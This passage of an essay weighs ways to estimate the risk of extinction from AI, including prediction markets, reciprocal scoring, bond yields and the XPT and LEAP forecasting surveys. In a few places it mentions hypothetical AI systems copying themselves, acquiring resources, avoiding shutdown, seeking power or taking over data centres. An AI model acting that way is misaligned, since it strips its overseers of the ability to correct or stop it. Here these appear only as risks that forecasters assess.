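The larger difficulty is inferring the risk of extinction from expected growth, since an economic boom might be good news. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a bet on extreme economic change by 2044. Karnofsky expects AI to transform the economy but hasn't decided whether the change will be dramatically good or dramatically bad. He is betting on the size of the change, so his bet doesn't show how worried he is.

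A contract on a harmful event, such as the AI-assisted attack on the power grid in Hickman's example, is closer to what a government wants to know. It still needs a link to the catastrophe:

P(catastrophe) = P(warning) × P(catastrophe | warning) + P(no warning) × P(catastrophe | no warning)

Suppose a contract on the attack trades at 20 cents, implying a 20% chance that it happens. If catastrophe has a 10% chance after an attack and a 1% chance otherwise, its overall probability is 2.8%. If it has a 40% chance after an attack, the overall probability is 8.8%. The market supplies only the 20%, so somebody has to guess the other probabilities. An exchange could add contracts on later stages, such as an AI system taking over data centres, but the last step to extinction would never have a price.

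The warning contracts are still worth having, because officials could prepare for a grid attack whether or not it leads to extinction. But the contracts can't settle a disagreement between someone who puts the risk of extinction at 3% and someone who puts it at 9%.

### Scoring forecasters against one another

A forecasting panel has a similar problem to a market. Nobody can grade a forecast of extinction, so forecasters lose nothing by making no effort. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes paying forecasters to predict one another's answers. The organizer divides forecasters with good records into separate teams, asks each person to predict the other team's median answer, and awards larger prizes for closer predictions.

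This would be pointless if everyone settled on a lazy answer. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win only if all three answers match. They could all write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, they have to do it too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains this using the idea of a Schelling point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it. If forecasters expect each other to aim for accuracy, the natural Schelling point is the truth.

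Karger and his colleagues tested this on 1,284 people in June 2021. Participants made forecasts about four weeks ahead on topics such as the weather, oil prices and Covid-19 cases. One group could win prizes for good Brier scores, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third by lottery, whatever they answered. On a standardized measure of error, where lower is better, the typical result was −0.53 for the first group, −0.52 for the second and −0.34 for the third. Predicting the panel therefore produced median forecasts about as accurate as predicting the events, though forecasts of the full range of outcomes were slightly worse. In a second study, two teams of a dozen top forecasters estimated how 13 policies would change the number of American deaths from Covid-19. The teams' estimates converged, and Karger and his colleagues think the teams' ranking of the policies holds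 up in hindsight.

These results are good reason to use the method on questions where careful people find the same evidence. Anyone who looks up June temperatures in New York will expect a panel of experts to have done so too. The method is riskier for questions about extinction, because the example with Anna assumes that serious modelling leads everyone to the same number. Harms and Bentham's Bulldog have both thought hard about AI risk and still disagree widely.

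A forecaster who thinks extinction has a 20% chance, but expects the other team's median to be 1%, will win more by writing 1%. Karger and his colleagues recognize this danger. They reply that people with strong records have little reason to expect bias from one another, but that depends on whether those records are a guide to accuracy about extinction. The paper's mathematical model also depends on each forecaster receiving an unbiased signal of the truth. If the whole community's estimates were ten times too high or too low, the prizes would go to the people who best matched those mistaken estimates.

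The paper has a better answer for private information. If each member of a 50-person team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the whole team has only a 0.5% chance of missing it. A forecaster who has read the article can therefore expect the other team to know about it. This helps with facts, which one person can pass on to the rest, but not with a dissenter's argument that everyone has already heard and rejected.

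*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock 2022) still recommends the method for existential risk, as a supplement to ordinary scoring, and the XPT used it. The method gives forecasters a reason to work hard and to understand people who disagree with them.

### Markets that settle on their own forecasts

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, turn the same idea into a kind of market:

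1. Forecasters take turns to state a probability, and each can see all the earlier answers.
2. After every answer, the market closes with some fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last.
3. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee.
4. Everyone else earns more the more her answer improved on the one before it, judged against the final answer.

The final forecaster has seen everyone else's answers, so her own should contain the most information. It therefore stands in for the truth. If P is the final probability and q is an earlier forecaster's answer, that answer scores

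P × ln q + (1 − P) × ln(1 − q)

and her payment is her score minus the previous forecaster's. Suppose the previous answer was 5%, she says 10%, and the final answer is 20%. Her score is about −0.545 and the previous one is −0.640, so she earns 0.095 units. If the final answer is 5%, she loses about 0.017. A group that lazily repeats the same number earns nothing, since nobody improves on anybody.

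Srinivasan and his co-authors prove that honest answers are an equilibrium, assuming that everyone starts from the same prior and differs only in the evidence they have seen. That assumption is reasonable for doctors reading different test results, but disputes about AI risk are largely about priors. A forecaster who starts from 0.1% will interpret the earlier answers very differently from one who starts from 20%, so the payments will depend on which of them answers last. Srinivasan and his co-authors also note that the few practical tests of such methods have had mixed results.

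A simpler version would let people trade an ordinary contract and settle it at its own last price. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) objects that such a market is a bubble, because the contract has no value apart from what the next buyer will pay. In one market on whether scientific experiments would replicate, the replications took so long that the organizers paid traders according to the final prices. The market predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, but the traders had expected payment on the actual results, so their accuracy doesn't show how people would trade if they knew in advance that only the price mattered.

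### The argument from interest rates

All of these workarounds need somebody to set up a new bet or tournament. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the bond market already contains the information. Someone who expects AI to make her rich in ten years has less reason to save today, and so does someone who expects it to kill her. If many people saved less, borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates. Low long-term rates would then mean that investors expect neither outcome soon.

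The simplest version uses an equation that economists call the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, ρ measures impatience, and σ measures how willing people are to shift their spending between years. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%. Growth of 30% a year, which Chow and his co-authors use to define transformative AI, gives 31%.

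A yearly risk of death makes people value the future less, as impatience does. If everyone expected a 1% chance of extinction each year, a 2% interest rate would rise to about 3%. Stock prices are harder to interpret because fast growth could raise them while extinction risk would lower them. Either would raise interest rates, but a government couldn't tell from even a large rise whether investors expected fast growth or extinction.

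In an earlier online post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from the low 30- to 50-year real rates of the time that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly underestimating it. An investor who believes markets are underestimating it can bet against bonds. If the real rate on a 30-year bond that makes a single payment at the end rises from 2.75% to 3.75%, the bond's price falls by about a quarter. She profits as soon as other investors adopt her view, without waiting for the catastrophe, which is an advantage over an extinction contract. But if they don't adopt it before the catastrophe, she never gets paid.

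The argument is much better at detecting high probabilities than moderate ones. A bond is worth nothing to a lender who is dead when it matures, so she needs extra interest to make up for that chance. The table shows roughly how much she needs each year, in percentage points:

| Chance of extinction before the bond matures | 10-year bond | 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.35 |
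| 50% | 7.2 | 2.3 |

If investors priced in a 50% risk of AI catastrophe within ten years, the effect on interest rates would be obvious. But going from a 1% risk to a 10% risk would change the yield on a 30-year bond by about a third of a percentage point, and ordinary economic news can move rates by that much.

### Objections and later tests

Chow and his co-authors support the link between growth and interest rates with data from inflation-linked bonds and surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. Real rates were usually higher where expected growth was higher. But forecasters did not expect 30% growth in any of these countries, so applying the result to AI means extending it far beyond the data.

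They also list cases in which the link fails. One is uncertainty, which makes people save more in case things go badly. With σ at 1, the rule then becomes r = ρ + g − ½ × the variance of growth. If AI raised expected growth from 1% to 3%, but with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the rate would stay at 2%. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that some kinds of economic growth may matter less for saving than others. If AI keeps producing new things worth buying, for instance, people will still want money in the future however rich they are. That objection doesn't apply to extinction, because nobody would be alive to buy them.

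The effect of AI on interest rates also depends on who receives the gains. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reports a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. In such models, the gains can go mainly to shareholders, while people who buy safe bonds expect to become poorer and so save more. But in an earlier model (Maresca 2025), households compete to accumulate wealth before transformative AI arrives, and the expectation of AI pushes interest rates up. Because the direction of the effect depends on the model's assumptions, it is hard to infer from interest rates whether markets expect transformative AI.

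The most direct test so far fits poorly with the original argument. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) tracked US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were largest when Metaculus forecasters had brought forward their date for general AI around the release, which is when the Ramsey rule would predict a rise.

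In a simple model, the average release lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. If those reductions added up over 30 releases, investors must have started with an estimate of about 3% a year, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi question this reading because the effect is so large, and they discuss others. AI might enrich households that save a lot. It might also improve the government's finances and so make its debt safer, as Kung and Paron suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. The change in yields also seems to depend on who can use the model. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, in Andrews and Farboodi's account, found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones.

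So investors do seem to react to AI, but economists disagree about what the reaction means. The rise in interest rates in recent years doesn't settle the matter. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, estimate that the natural real rate, the level that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed, has risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but that its movements in the three-day periods around AI news add up to a fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government budgets explained only about a fifth of the rise. AI may also affect rates through construction. Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, reports that spending on data centres is pushing rates up, although weaker housing investment offsets this for now.

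Halperin said in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that the 30-year real interest rate was 2.75% at the end of March 2026, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the normal historical range. He takes this as evidence that investors don't expect growth of 30%, or even 10%, any time soon, but says an expected rise in growth to 5% would be hard to detect. An expected risk of extinction would also be hard to detect. If investors shared Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, the ten-year real rate would be about one percentage point higher than otherwise. The natural rate has risen by about that much since 2020, which Christensen and Rudebusch call a puzzle.

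## How far the estimates agree, and how much the wording of the question moves them

Most of the estimates of extinction risk that a government hears come from surveys and panels, because bond yields and prediction markets don't show how likely people think extinction is. Those estimates run from less than one in a million to 70% and higher. They vary because respondents disagree, but also because organizers ask about different events, over different periods and in different words.

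### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Of the experts, 32 specialized in AI and the rest in nuclear war, biological threats, climate or long-run risks in general. Some summaries list 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but that can't be right, because 88 superforecasters answered the question about extinction from AI.

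According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), everyone in the debate first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters then discussed the questions with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, before the organizers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts. Participants could change their forecasts after each round. They could win prizes for writing persuasive reasons and, on questions about dates after 2030, for predicting the other participants' answers.

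On extinction, participants gave the probability that AI would wipe out humanity, or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, by each of three dates. A separate question covered AI catastrophe, with its lower threshold of 10% of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar reported these medians:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
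| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters', but by 2100 it is only eight times as high. The gap in percentage points grows, from 0.02 to 2.6. Someone calculating expected deaths would therefore find a larger disagreement about 2100 than about 2030, even though the ratio is smaller.

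Which danger forecasters rank higher can also depend on the death toll specified in the question. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). Some participants doubted that even a hostile AI would kill everyone, because millions of people live in very remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them.

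Estimates also varied enormously within each group. The highest superforecaster estimate for 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. The pseudonymous blogger titotal reports in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI experts' estimates for the next few years ran from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that superforecasters and experts did not materially move each other's views over months of argument, although the prizes rewarded persuasion. Practical problems may partly explain this. Some participants later said that they were already tired when the two groups met, and that typed comments were a poor way to settle such complicated questions. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, which left fewer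 experts to argue with.

The people who best predicted other participants' answers gave lower estimates. Among the top fifth on this measure, the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, though only five experts were in that group. If people who predict others' answers well are also more accurate about the distant future, these lower figures deserve more weight. But superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, which could explain their advantage without making them more accurate about AI.

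### What changes if AGI arrives

After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arisen by 2070, meaning roughly that cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 1%. The same people had put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.225% during the tournament, so the institute and Hadshar concluded that the assumption had more than quadrupled their estimate. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%.

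However, the follow-up question asked for the probability of human extinction and didn't say that AI had to cause it. During the tournament, superforecasters had already given 1% to extinction from *any* cause by 2100, and the experts as a whole had given 6%. If participants took the new question literally, the assumption of AGI may have changed their answers very little. The comparison is sound if they thought the question was still about AI, but the answers alone don't show how they read it.

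The figures for extinction from AI and extinction from all causes are easy to mix up. Karger, who led the XPT, recalled its figures for extinction from AI as 6% and 1% in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Those are the medians for extinction from all causes, and the AI figures are 3% and 0.38%.

### Looking for the source of the disagreement

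In a follow-up study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed even more sharply: 11 experts who were worried about AI, and 11 sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and others in effective altruism suggested the worried participants. Over eight weeks in 2023, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and talking to the other side, compared with 31 hours for the typical worried participant.

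They estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million. This definition is wider than extinction but much narrower than Carlsmith's, which also counts a permanent loss of human control.

The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of this small change came from the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

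The participants were more successful at working out what would change their minds. They looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would alter their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, Karger told Rodriguez, and said that if it happened they would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, which is still a twentieth of the worried group's median.

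Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Otherwise, the two groups differed in what would change their minds. Worried participants mostly wanted to know how alignment research would go. They would also become much more worried if major powers went to war, perhaps because governments would then rush to build more powerful AI. Sceptics wanted evidence of lethal new technologies or of an AI system actually seeking power. AI's effect on the economy over the next few years would not have changed either group's views much, so growth figures will probably not settle the argument.

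The groups agreed far more about the long run. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans cognitively in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Over the next thousand years, the worried group gave a 40% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI, and the sceptics gave 30%. Rodriguez took this to mean that the sceptics also expect things to go badly, but later.

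The thousand-year question covered a longer period and also counted milder disasters, such as AI halving the population or making most people's lives miserable, so either change might explain the agreement. Better evidence for Rodriguez's reading comes from a question about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

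The two groups also started from different comparisons. Sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. Worried participants began with the extinctions of large mammals that followed the arrival of humans on most continents, and they put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. None of the cruxes for 2030 bears directly on which comparison is better.

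### LEAP's figures for slow and rapid progress

The most recent of the institute's surveys asks about two possible futures separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the ninth round of LEAP, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. In the slow future, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert gave these probabilities of an AI catastrophe, defined as in the XPT:

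| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100. The institute calculated each person's ratio of AI risk to total risk, and the median was about two-thirds assuming rapid progress and 30% assuming slow progress.

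The fivefold difference doesn't mean that slowing AI down would cut the risk by four-fifths. Progress might be slow because governments had cooperated to restrain it, for instance, and that cooperation could reduce the risk in other ways. Some forecasters also expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before AI could kill 10% of humanity.

Experts and superforecasters were much closer on smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Superforecasters therefore don't always give lower figures than experts on AI. The gap in the XPT was over much larger disasters, where there is far less experience to draw on.

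### The correction to LEAP

The experts' overall estimate of the risk depends on how likely rapid progress is, so neither 2% nor 10% is that estimate. In 2025 the institute misreported its own figure for the likelihood of rapid progress.

Its report on LEAP said that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match the rapid scenario. But the organizers had asked participants what *percentage of LEAP panelists* would choose that scenario as the best match in 2030. A forecast of votes is different from a probability. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a probability of p. She expects 90% of panelists to recognize it if it happens, and 20% to choose "rapid" mistakenly if it doesn't. Her best forecast of the share of votes is

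p × 90% + (1 − p) × 20%

If p is 23%, she should forecast 36% of the votes. If she forecasts 23% of the votes, her p is only about 4%. With a more reliable panel, in which 10% of members vote wrongly whichever answer is correct, a forecast of 23% would imply a p of about 16%.

This difference also affects estimates of catastrophe. A rough illustration can leave out the survey's middle scenario and use the 2026 figures for the risk by 2100, which are 10% with rapid progress and 2% otherwise. A 23% chance of rapid progress then gives an overall risk of 3.8%, and a 4% chance gives 2.3%.

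Nobody can correct the 2025 figure by working backwards in this way, because some participants misread the question too. At least one superforecaster admitted that he had given his own probability of rapid progress. The scenario descriptions filled three and a half pages, so it was easy to lose track of the question.

The institute corrected its report after two readers pointed out the mistake. It had a good reason to ask for a forecast of votes, because panelists may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but their votes can still be counted and the forecasts graded. Asking for a probability as well would have solved the problem by showing what people believed. The mistake affected one question out of 18, but people wanting a single figure for rapid progress were most likely to quote that one.

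### People who already worry about AI

Surveys of people who work on AI safety give much higher figures. In February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, 59 attendees gave a median probability of 25% for "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The high median is unsurprising because people who think the risk is tiny seldom choose this work.

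The question didn't mention AI. One respondent said that most of his probability came from the effects of technology in general, such as a nuclear war after civilization collapsed. Respondents also meant different things by disempowerment. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which he thought might not be bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence. Two people who expected the same future could therefore have given very different answers.

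People in this group who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of the risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in expected timing account for about 6% of the variation in those estimates. Timing seems to explain more of the disagreement between worried people and sceptics than of the disagreement among worried people.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people who attended a Harvard event in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development continued *unimpeded* was 70%. Someone who expected governments to step in could give that answer and still think the real risk was low. The respondents had also chosen to attend and had just heard the arguments. Soares, who helped run the survey,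 works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as does Harms.

A headline could present all of the following figures as p(doom):

| Who answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 | 0.38% |
| XPT AI experts | The same | 3% |
| Sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues | AI causes extinction or a million-year collapse by 2100 | 0.12% |
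| Worried group in Rosenberg and colleagues | The same | 20% |
| LEAP experts | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid) |
| Safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |
| Audience in Kestin and Soares | Extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development is unimpeded | 70% |

The fairest comparison over time is between LEAP and the XPT's question on catastrophe, since both use the same threshold. In 2022 the XPT's AI experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, with no assumption about the speed of progress. In 2026 LEAP's experts gave 10% even assuming rapid progress. The drop may reflect whom the organizers recruited more than any decline in experts' worry, because the panels were different and about 42% of the XPT's experts had been to an effective altruism meetup.

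### One chance in how many?

The wording of a question can change the estimates far more than any of these definitions does. As part of its work on the XPT, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates, who gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures are close to the experts'.

The institute then asked people from the same sample again, this time showing them ten events with known odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median answer was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause, and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

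The estimate of extinction risk from AI fell by a factor of 600,000, from 2% to 1 in 30 million. With a world population of 8 billion, that lowers the expected deaths from 160 million to about 270. A government that surveyed the public to decide how much to spend on AI safety could justify an enormous programme or almost nothing, depending on which version of the question it used.

Titotal attributes the drop to anchoring, the tendency of people who are unsure to stay close to a number they have just seen. Both new medians are slightly lower than the odds of a newborn becoming president, as if people had found the least likely example on the list and gone a little lower. Asking for percentages may also push answers up. Percentages in everyday life are nearly always between 1 and 100, so someone who means "very unlikely" writes 1% or 2%. On this account, the graduates held the same vague opinion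 throughout and gave different numbers because the format of the question changed.

The institute changed the format and the examples together, so the test can't separate their effects. The institute could separate them by showing some people rare events as percentages (0.0003% for death by lightning) and others common events as odds (1 in 6 for rolling a five).

We also can't assume that experts would react in the same way. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among experts, because most had firm views before the tournament, and among superforecasters, because they are used to handling probabilities. That is plausible but untested. The effect on the public was so large that even a thousandth of it would change an estimate 600-fold, far more than the eightfold gap between the XPT's experts and superforecasters. Karger told Rodriguez in an interview that "we don't know how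 to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

### Noise or worldview

Titotal concludes that estimates of existential risk are too uncertain to be informative and are more likely to confuse people than to help them. Besides anchoring, he points to the lack of limits on how wrong a guess about extinction can be. Someone guessing the population of Tanzania, by contrast, knows it is larger than a village's and no larger than China's, so she can't be wrong by more than a factor of about 100,000. Even plentiful data may not help. A curve fitted to more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, extended to the death of everyone on earth, gives a probability of 3 in a billion over 50 years. But the curve's exponent varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period of the data, and the extension covers about seven powers of ten, so a difference of 1.5 in the exponent would change the answer by a factor of about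 30 billion.

He also thinks that a community can settle on a number by accident. If the first prominent person to study a new danger says 5%, others treat 5% as the moderate position and stay near it. If she had said 0.1%, they might have settled there instead.

However, the differences between the XPT's two groups were too consistent to look like pure noise. The AI experts' median was higher at all three dates, for both catastrophe and extinction, whereas random errors would mostly cancel in groups of this size. Karger also says that participants' beliefs about different risks were correlated, which might reflect a general view of how fragile the world is. In the 2023 debates, people could summarize their opponents' arguments well but kept their own estimates. The two groups' final estimates in those debates were 170 times apart, a much larger gap than the factor of ten by which Carlsmith's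 estimate drifted with his mood.

So the numbers seem to reflect real differences in outlook. Consistency doesn't make either outlook correct, since a scale that always reads five kilos too heavy is also consistent. Short-term accuracy doesn't show which is right either, because the two groups did about equally well on the 38 XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

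Karger and colleagues suggest a less flattering explanation for the lack of movement: participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run. That pattern also fits a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only once it is much more capable. The same people also overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run. This is harder to explain in another way, and it suggests that they had not fully taken in how many well-informed people disagreed with them.

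Such surveys may be most useful when repeated. Karger compares them to the surveys of expected inflation that economists have run for decades. If a percentage format makes everyone's answer ten times too high, it will probably do so every year, so a doubling of the median would still mean people had become more worried. Comparing years works only if the organizers keep the same question and much the same panel. LEAP kept the XPT's 10% threshold, but it tied the question to the speed of AI progress and asked a different panel.

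A single pooled figure is less useful when the disagreement is about worldview. In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, the ordinary average of the two groups' final medians is about 10%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives about 1.7%. Neither is close to what either group believes. If the groups were weighted by size, inviting twice as many sceptics would have lowered both averages without adding any information about AI.

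## Whether skill on short-term questions carries over to extinction

The median AI expert in the XPT put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A government choosing between these figures might ask which group forecasts better. The XPT tests this more closely than the IARPA tournaments do, because the people who estimated the risk of extinction also answered questions about the next few years. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known.

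### The 38 questions

The forecasters badly underestimated AI. They had forecast how well language models would do on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). They had also forecast when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual result:

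| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold level in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

*AI forecasting two years in*, a 2023 review, reports that an earlier group of paid forecasters had made the same mistake on such benchmarks, with the actual scores far out in the upper tail of their predictions. The experts its author talked to had underestimated progress too.

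The experts gave each result in the table two to four times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. If the four results were independent, a Bayesian could multiply these ratios to get odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' picture of AI progress. But AI abilities tend to advance together, and if we count the four results as one piece of evidence, the ratio is about 3 to 1.

Like the logarithmic score, these ratios use only the probability that each group gave to what happened. On questions with several possible answers, the Brier score also depends on the probabilities given to the wrong answers. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) shows that it can therefore give a better score to a forecaster who gave the actual result a 50% probability than to one who gave it 55%.

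The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but this made them more accurate only on AI. People who choose a field because they think it will change the world might expect fast change in either case, so the experts' better AI forecasts are weaker evidence of special insight than they first appear.

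Superforecasters and experts working in their own field were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The superforecasters and experts easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute attributes this to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

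Thirty-eight questions are too few to rule out a real difference between the groups. Metaculus Journal's *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* simulated contests between a perfect forecaster, who knew the true probability, and others whose forecasts contained random errors. A forecaster who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat the perfect one in about 24% of contests with 50 questions. Even with 100 questions, a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time. The simulation assumed that the questions were independent, which the XPT's questions about AI were not.

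### From benchmarks to extinction

The institute also found that the more accurate participants did not tend to give higher or lower estimates of existential risk. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was significant.

This weakens the usual reason for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38%. If skill at ordinary forecasting also helped with extinction, we might expect the best forecasters in the tournament to cluster around some figure, high or low. But the finding is not strong evidence that skill doesn't carry over, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. Suppose scores on those questions have a correlation of 0.5 with real skill, and real skill has a correlation of 0.3 with estimates of extinction risk. The study would then find a correlation of about 0.15, which is roughly the smallest that can be distinguished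 from zero with 169 people.

The results on AI progress don't show that the experts' 3% is right either. Someone can correctly predict that an AI will win a mathematics medal and still be wrong about whether people can control more powerful systems. The sceptics and worried participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' study largely agreed about how capable AI would be by 2100 but disagreed about what would follow. Nobody has scored a forecast of those consequences.

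Faster progress can still raise an estimate by leaving more time for things to go wrong. The LEAP experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress, which gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. If a superforecaster accepted both figures and the benchmark results persuaded him to raise his probability of rapid progress from 5% to 20%, his overall estimate would rise from 2.4% to 3.6%. That increase is substantial but much smaller than the eightfold gap between the XPT groups' estimates of extinction risk.

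The two simple rules are even less useful for estimating the risk of extinction. A rule that always predicts no change gives extinction a probability of zero, and that forecast would be correct in every year before an extinction. The rule's success on the 38 questions is a good reason to expect hydrogen prices to change slowly, but it isn't evidence about the chance of an event that would break every trend.

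### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor think more questions wouldn't help much. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they imagine two forecasters, one who gives extinction from AI a 1% chance and another who gives it one in a million. The first has the better track record, but she may have earned it on everyday events while overestimating very small risks ten-thousandfold. Narayanan and Kapoor say no scoring rule would penalize this error enough for anyone to notice.

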